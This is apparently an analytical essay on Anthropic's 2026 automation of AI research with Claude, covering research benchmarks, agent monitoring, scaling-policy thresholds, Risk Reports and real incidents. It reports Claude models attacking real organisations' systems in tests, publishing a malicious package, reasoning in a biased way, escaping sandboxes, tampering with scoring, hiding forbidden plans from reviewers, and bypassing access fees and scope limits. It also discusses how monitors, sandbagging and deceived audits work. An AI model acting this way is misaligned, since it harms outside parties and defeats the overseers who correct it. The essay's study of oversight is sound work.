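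The largest improvement was on a task with a precise score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warned against reading the 52-fold result as a speedup of real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

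Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that the essay contained "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", in a post quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*. The essay's caveats count in its favour, although many are in footnotes and the headlines mostly repeated the 80% figure.

### Choosing the next step

To test research judgment, Anthropic used records of Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. In each session, a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a model's poor benchmark score, took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed several Claude models the session up to the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

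On 129 of these moments, Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the newer model is probably better, but by an uncertain amount.

Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and it acknowledged that the comparison was not like for like. To check whether the judge was biased, it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had already chosen well. In those cases, the models' suggestions did better only about 20% of the time.

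This second figure is reassuring about the judge, because a judge that always preferred Claude's suggestions would have preferred them in both groups. But the 64% comes only from decisions that were easy to improve on, so Claude could do well on those and still make worse decisions than the researcher overall. A model that replaced the researcher would also have to make the decisions the researcher got right, without knowing which were which.

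Suppose Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better than the researcher's decision 64% of the time in the first situation and 20% in the second. If both were equally common, its suggestion would be better 42% of the time. Researchers would have to go astray in about two-thirds of their decisions before its suggestions were better more often than not. This calculation may slightly understate the model's performance, because the 20% describes several models together, and a model that suggested the same good step as the researcher presumably didn't count as better. Even so, the results support using Claude for a second opinion when a researcher is stuck much more than they support letting it direct the research.

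The Princeton study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) points to a similar weakness. In what it calls a shadow evaluation, agents were given the central question of a strong paper that had not yet been published, and the paper's original authors graded the result. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the graders knew the problem better than an ordinary reviewer would, though they may have favored their own approach. On two papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. In April, by contrast, Claude agents did very well when a server scored every attempt.

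Anthropic anticipated the objection that choosing the right problem matters most, and replied that large breakthroughs are rare and most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude could automate much of this even if it never developed good research taste, while people concentrated on setting the direction. This argument is stronger for capabilities research than for alignment research, because a crashed training run is easy to notice, while a model that has learned to hide a fault may seem to work normally.

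### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published broader figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the research AI performs, how well people and automated systems oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The first of these is the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. Mint reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, where Claude does most of a task under supervision. Claude was at AL3 or above for more than 90% of the work, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, under close human direction.

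Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. The records may overstate what agents contribute, because a researcher can spend days choosing an experiment and write two lines about it, while an agent that runs fifty experiments leaves many records. Claude may also misjudge how much another Claude contributed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies. If the ratings were wrong in the same way in both months, the increase would still be real. But because some tasks matter far more than others, Claude's 26% share of the work is not necessarily its share of the progress.

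In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It reviewed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A second system checked the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

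Business Today adds that the second system flagged one or two records in every thousand. The weekly total must therefore have been 50 to 100 million records, of which about one in every one to two million reached a person this way. The people who set the tasks also see the results, which provides another human check. But other AI systems do nearly all the checking of individual actions.

### Safety's share

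The index gives one figure for all AI research and development and does not separate alignment research from capabilities work. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents covers research and engineering together. None of the three measurements counts staff.

Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week, from 13 to 20 July, went to safety work. For AI-driven research, safety's share was about 12%. Business Today notes that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power.

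The difference between 6% and 12% suggests that Anthropic has not neglected safety research as it automates. But the difference could also exist because capabilities researchers run large training experiments that people direct, which would increase the total computing power used and lower safety's share of it. Even in AI-driven research, other work received about seven times as much computing power as safety.

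"Safety work" is also broader than alignment research. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, for Bloomberg, Ghaffary describes the same percentages as spending on safety monitoring. If the category includes monitoring the 30,000 agents, alignment research received less than 6%. One week is also a small sample, and a single large experiment could change the result.

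By the end of November, Anthropic had adopted a waiting period that exempts safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before letting the model do research on future models. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Dario Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

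The exemption gives safety researchers two weeks with the strongest model before anyone can use it to advance capabilities. But it also lets a model begin alignment work before people have finished studying whether it is aligned. A hidden fault in the model may do the most harm in alignment research.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

By October 2026, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average, in informal Slack polls and interviews, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

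Anthropic cites Amdahl's law as a reason for the gap. Under this rule from computing, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If Claude does half of a project 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast Claude could no more than double the project's speed. Anthropic had already run into this limit by June, when people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

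Estimates of the speedup in the company's overall progress are therefore much lower than 12. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the report). In September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 but did not find a sustained doubling, as Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, raised the estimate to about 1.7.

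METR's outside assessment came closest to finding a doubling in the rate of progress. According to the Indian Express, it found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included unreleased Anthropic models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

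The 1.9 could be too high or too low. Infobae notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as Claude takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to this in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion.

These estimates describe how quickly models improve at well-defined tasks, a pace that alignment research has to keep up with. None of them measures alignment research itself.

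### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold that is met when AI assistance doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner traces how the company changed its account of that threshold in its share offering documents. Anthropic warned in the first version, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the amendment of 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

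In its latest amendment, dated 10 November, Anthropic replaced that warning with a determination that the threshold has been met. It based this determination on its general rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on measurements of existing ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Forecasts are useful here because a benchmark score reflects how fast research was going when the model was being developed, so a company that waits for the scores will react late. But readers have to take the forecasts on trust. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the relevant forecasts.

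Anthropic warned in its November amendment, summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, that its models could advance faster than it could develop and test the measures to keep them safe. It said it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. In the original filing, it also warned that models could pass on their flaws to later models, and that these would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

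Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warnings alone don't show that Anthropic considers these outcomes likely. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to emphasise the acceleration. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors may see the same threshold both as a danger and as a sign that the plan is working.

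### Three futures and an offer to slow down

In June, Anthropic described three ways in which this could continue.

- **Progress stalls.** Larger training runs bring smaller gains, research judgment turns out to need a new idea, or chips and electricity run short. Existing models still change the economy as more people use them. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because it has not yet seen any of the trends it measures level off.
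- **Efficiency gains compound.** AI systems do most of the development, while people set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thought this was where it was probably heading. People and AI systems would also have to work together to build ways of verifying what the AI systems produce.
- **AI systems build their successors.** Full recursive self-improvement arrives, and the supply of computing power largely determines the pace. People mostly oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

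Anthropic wrote that it is "least certain about" how the alignment problem gets solved in the third future, if it does. The models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they find none. Or the occasional misalignment in today's models might compound as each generation builds the next, until people lose control. Anthropic added that people might be unable to build the tools to tell which of these was happening.

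This admission matters because alignment research would be fully automated in the third future. Both good outcomes also depend on the models already being well aligned when automation begins, because a misaligned model would have no reason to look for a better solution or to stop.

Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, so that alignment research and society could keep up. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) described this as urging an industry-wide pause, which goes further than what Anthropic wrote. A coordinated pause would require well-resourced companies in several countries to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, and a way to detect training runs, which are much easier to conceal than missile silos. Anthropic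 argued that one company could pause immediately by itself, but that this would mainly change who was in the lead.

Anthropic has since taken a small step on its own by postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay in the essay he published on 30 November. Freedom Bunker reports that no particular incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay and the 14-day rule apply to new models, so existing ones can continue to do research on capabilities as well as safety.

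## The conditions Anthropic sets for trusting its models

Anthropic sets out mainly in the RSP what a model must show before people rely on its research. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. In February it added the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic wrote none of these documents specifically for alignment research, so most of the conditions concern AI research in general or the risk of a catastrophe.

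### Earlier thresholds for AI research

The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the changelog in the 2026 version, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024, which would prompt more testing but no automatic increase in safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, because progress might then outpace its ability to assess new risks. In March 2025 it split that threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one when it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems' effective scale.

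If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that named the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

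### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In version 3.0, AI would cross the research threshold if it compressed two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is much harder because doubling the work rarely doubles the progress.

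Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, a developer can reach the threshold in either of two ways. Its models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Or there might be "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
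2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress if it continued.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

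The July revision settled that AI does not cross the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools double it again, the observed pace is unchanged. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives little sign of that. The reasoning is sound, but the revision also removed one way of reaching the threshold, and it came a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold.

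The threshold concerns the speed of capabilities research. Agents could take a company past it by making training code much faster, even if they were very bad at judging whether a safety argument was sound.

### What crossing the threshold requires

These requirements now matter in practice because Anthropic has told investors that it has met the threshold. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable". If the Risk Report covers such a model, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions, at least one outside organisation must review a nearly complete version. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their assessment. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise criticise the report and the company's conduct.

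Anthropic also plans to have protections in place by this point, including unusually strong security, comprehensive records of AI development that AI systems search for problems, and alignment assessments that use interpretability.

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry include a more demanding condition. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Because AI systems might by then do much of the research behind that argument, and might be good at deceiving people, Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards" and a careful analysis of whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence. This is the policy's most direct response to the circularity objection. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry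 recommendations by itself.

Anthropic commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic must match their safety measures before it continues. Neither commitment applies if a close competitor cannot make such an argument.

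### The dropped pledge to pause

The earlier rule applied regardless of what competitors did. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, a model that had passed a capability threshold needed the corresponding safeguards before Anthropic could release it. The company summed up its commitment as not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge in version 3.0. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever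 it thought this appropriate.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, cautiously accepts the change. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Since Anthropic can change the text at any time, he thinks the policy depends on trusting the company. In an exchange with Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

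Anthropic's argument is strongest for dangers that any developer could create, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, because Anthropic's restraint prevents little if a rival is about to release such a model. The argument is much weaker for using AI in alignment research, because a rival's carelessness does not make unreliable research more reliable. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional rule against relying on alignment results that nobody had adequately checked, while making its other pauses conditional on what competitors do.

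### Roadmap goals that rely on AI labour

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dates for Anthropic's goals, which the company calls public targets, not hard commitments. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of leading researchers. Several of the goals call for AI systems to do safety work before then.

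| Goal | Work that AI does | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-class internal red-teaming | Finds ways around the filters that block help with dangerous weapons | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Fully automated attack investigations | Investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks | 1 January 2027 | Current |
| "Eyes on everything" | Searches central records of AI development for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems | 1 January 2027 | Current |
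| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Checks training data against the constitution and helps assess models | 1 October 2026 | Retired |

Anthropic's *Previous goals* reports an impressive red-teaming result. It compares the company's automated system with people who had competed for rewards between April and September 2026. The task was to get three generations of filters to let through answers to eight questions about biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of filter generation and question, and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the competitions had run for weeks or months. However, Anthropic judged the result itself and had yet to publish the details. Success was also fairly easy to recognise, as in the April and August experiments, because a filter either stops an attack or doesn't.

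The retired goal is closer to alignment research. Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the constitution, limited to those that "Claude itself can detect". It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also flagged nothing. The data may well have been fine, but the check can't reveal a conflict that Claude fails to recognise. Anthropic would have learned more by adding some harmful examples to the data and measuring how many Claude found.

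Anthropic had also promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly with models it had deliberately misaligned. It reports doing this less extensively than it had intended. In October 2026 the Roadmap contained dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none specifically for alignment, because Anthropic was still considering which alignment goals would be most useful. The only alignment promise left was to keep the public constitution up to date.

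### How a Risk Report argues that risk is low

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The practice began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk from misaligned models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 began its argument by claiming that past experience gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that the alignment assessment had found none, and that the model was not capable enough to undermine that assessment.

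Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. It has a longer argument with eight claims. Most of them concern the models' tendencies, their abilities, or the monitoring around them.

#### What the models tend to do

Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It also distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed misalignment that is both severe and pervasive.

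Anthropic supports this last claim with four kinds of evidence. In its view, experience with earlier Claude models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models and its review of how it trained the current models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". The overall judgment of "very unlikely" therefore depends on combining weaker pieces of evidence, which works best if they have different weaknesses. Anthropic relies on automated audits to assess both old and new models, so a fault that those audits can't detect would weaken both of the stronger pieces.

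#### What they could do unnoticed

Anthropic also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. If so, a model that attempts sabotage will probably be caught even if the alignment assessment is wrong.

However, the claim becomes harder to defend as models get better at research. An agent that can run a long alignment project unaided must be able to plan, keep track of complicated work and understand how audits function, and it would need much the same abilities to fool an audit. The RSP allows for this. Its arguments rely heavily on a model's limitations at first, and later more on monitoring and evidence of good intentions. For automated alignment research, the capability argument is therefore likely to fail at about the time people most want to hand over the work.

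#### What the monitoring would catch

Anthropic relies on sandboxes, code review, and automated monitors that block suspicious actions and search the records afterwards. It considers these safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.

To see how the claims work together, suppose there is a 4% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal and a 25% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If the two failures are unrelated, the risk is 1%. But a model that has learned to hide its goal from an AI auditor may also be good at hiding its actions from an AI monitor, in which case the second figure should be higher.

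The danger most relevant to alignment research is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse than it could across many tasks. Anthropic claims that its safeguards would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe too. Its argument takes up less than a page, compared with about six pages on other reversible threats inside the company. Yet Treutlein and colleagues had expected such sabotage to be much harder to catch than overt sabotage.

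The report acknowledges that models might be more capable of acting covertly than Anthropic believes, that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that they might recognise tests more often than expected. The last concern is more pressing given later evidence that Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. Claude also reviewed the assessment, as it did for some system cards.

### From "very low" to "low"

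Anthropic first raised its misalignment rating in this August report, and the higher rating appeared again in its September system cards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason even then. In October, the Roadmap still included a February passage describing the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low (though not negligible)".

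Under the RSP, the change to "low" does not require Anthropic to do anything differently. The policy adds a step only if Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and if its case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must then approve the Risk Report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

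### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these reports, with different levels of access. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research.

METR published two reviews of the August report. The lighter one, dated 20 October, covered the misalignment chapter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. This is useful support for the rating, but reviewers who rely on the company's own account can check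 its reasoning much better than its evidence.

METR had more access for its review of the chapter on automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, draws on extensive private data and agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it also finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", whereas Anthropic had concluded otherwise. After reading her colleagues' assessment of the company's acceleration, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

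If METR is right about July, the threshold gave less warning than intended. Almost four months after the date METR considered, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The delay made little difference to outside review, since METR reviewed the August report anyway, but it could matter more if a future threshold required a company to stop using a model for some kinds of research.

### What the constitution asks of Claude as a researcher

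The Risk Reports describe how Anthropic assesses its models. The constitution addresses the model directly, and Anthropic uses it in training, so its instructions are meant to shape what Claude does when it works as a researcher.

In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to sabotage its work or secretly hold back effort. If Claude evaluates or monitors other models, including its own copies and successors, it should do so as instructed, without special leniency. When it helps to develop a model, it should shape that model only as its instructions and the intentions behind them allow, and not steer it towards Claude's own opinions or try to preserve Claude's own traits. Anthropic also wants Claude to keep its work, and the models it helps to build, understandable to people.

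Anthropic explains that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. Claude should therefore support human oversight even when it is confident in its own judgment. In alignment research, a well-behaved Claude would want people to check its results. It might point out the weakest step in an experiment or explain a method in simpler terms.

These are sensible instructions for an automated researcher, and they address several faults that worry critics. But telling a model to be honest doesn't establish that it is. Some agents in the August experiment tried to disguise forbidden plans from a reviewer, although they ran on a Claude model released months after the constitution. Anthropic uses its automated alignment assessment to measure how well Claude follows the constitution, and that assessment also relies on Claude.

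### Is there a test for unchecked research?

None of these documents states a test that a model must pass before people may rely on its alignment research without checking it. The closest are two rules for models that Anthropic uses internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The RSP requires a Risk Report to cover any such model. Under the retired Roadmap goal, Anthropic would also put significantly more capable models of this kind through its alignment audit. But the goal set no passing score, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary use before the audit was complete, which Anthropic expected the officer would usually do.

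Anthropic avoids fixed tests because, it says, AI is changing too quickly to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. Since 2024 it has also argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger requires. This is a fair point about alignment in particular, since a model might recognise a well-known test and behave well only on that test. Still, Anthropic could specify the kind of evidence it needs without setting every test question in advance. For instance, it could adopt the hidden-error exercise that Bowkis and colleagues recommend and say beforehand what proportion of the errors a model must find.

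Anthropic relies on judgment rather than a test. Its staff gather audit results, monitoring records and interpretability evidence, and set out their argument in a Risk Report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and at least 200 employees can read the unredacted final version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the argument is good enough. Outside reviewers such as METR, and more recently the embedded evaluators, can disagree publicly but can't overrule the decision.

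The RSP's thresholds and the Risk Report's claims concern whether a model will cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging its successor or manipulating safety evidence. They do not set a standard for how often the model's research is right. A model with no hidden goals could meet all these conditions and still make the kind of honest mistake that Bowkis and colleagues fear, such as concluding that a flawed training method is safe. If people then used that method on a more capable model, the monitoring would not have detected anything suspicious.

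## Incidents in 2026 that bear on trust in Claude's work

Anthropic's case for relying on its models assumes that people or monitors will notice when a model misbehaves. Several events in the second half of 2026 tested that assumption outside planned experiments.

### The July disclosure

On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

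The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped without prompting once it concluded that the target was real.

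Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It argued that the models had a false description of their situation and pursued only the task they had been given.

### The September assessment

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. In an alignment assessment published on 9 September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified what they were doing, and for recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

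The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise the signs, but rarely did so while carrying out its plan.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it gave up its original plan only when told outright that it was on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task made the model stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of work. This finding also matters outside cybersecurity, because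 a research agent may work for days after reading its instructions.

Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check every classification by hand. It is more confident in the comparisons than in any single percentage.

### Misconfiguration or conduct

Press accounts disagreed about the cause. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of their testing environment, while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding had left the environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also stressed that no model had decided to escape.

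The September assessment added a fourth case, from January 2026, which gives the misconfiguration account some support. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the test gave it no way to do so. It then attacked an outside organisation's machine, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

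But misconfiguration can't explain an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test where the evaluators had deliberately given it access. The three models in the July disclosure also shared the same false premise, and only one of them stopped when it realised its target was real. The open connection let Claude reach real systems, but the models' conduct explains much of what happened next. Anthropic has moved towards this view. It still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented all four incidents, but says that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

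The biased reasoning is more worrying for automated research than the break-ins, because an agent could explain away inconvenient experimental results in the same way.

### What Anthropic paused

On 31 August, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones. It had also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Before restarting, it added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to state in every prompt what the model may and may not do.

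Both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk environments still needed manual review or an updated monitor. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

Anthropic also wrote that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The reassignment was part of a security effort that began in April, not a response to the July disclosure. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

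The same post describes training problems relevant to oversight. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, including opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of runs. Developers try to avoid this because many monitors depend on reading that text, and training on it may teach a model to hide its real thinking.

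Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to study the effects of flawed training environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with the mechanism that scored it. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that occurred.

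### The October report

On 9 October, Anthropic published a further report on unintended actions by its models, this time including some from everyday internal use. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that the cases came from the review of model records that Anthropic began in July. Anthropic first looked at cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, then widened the search to tests on live websites, training environments and internal work.

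Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases that resemble ordinary research:

- **Overstepped scope.** Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a university's public tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run the calculations there.
- **Bypassed access rules.** While working for a researcher at the company, Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency's database without paying the required fee.
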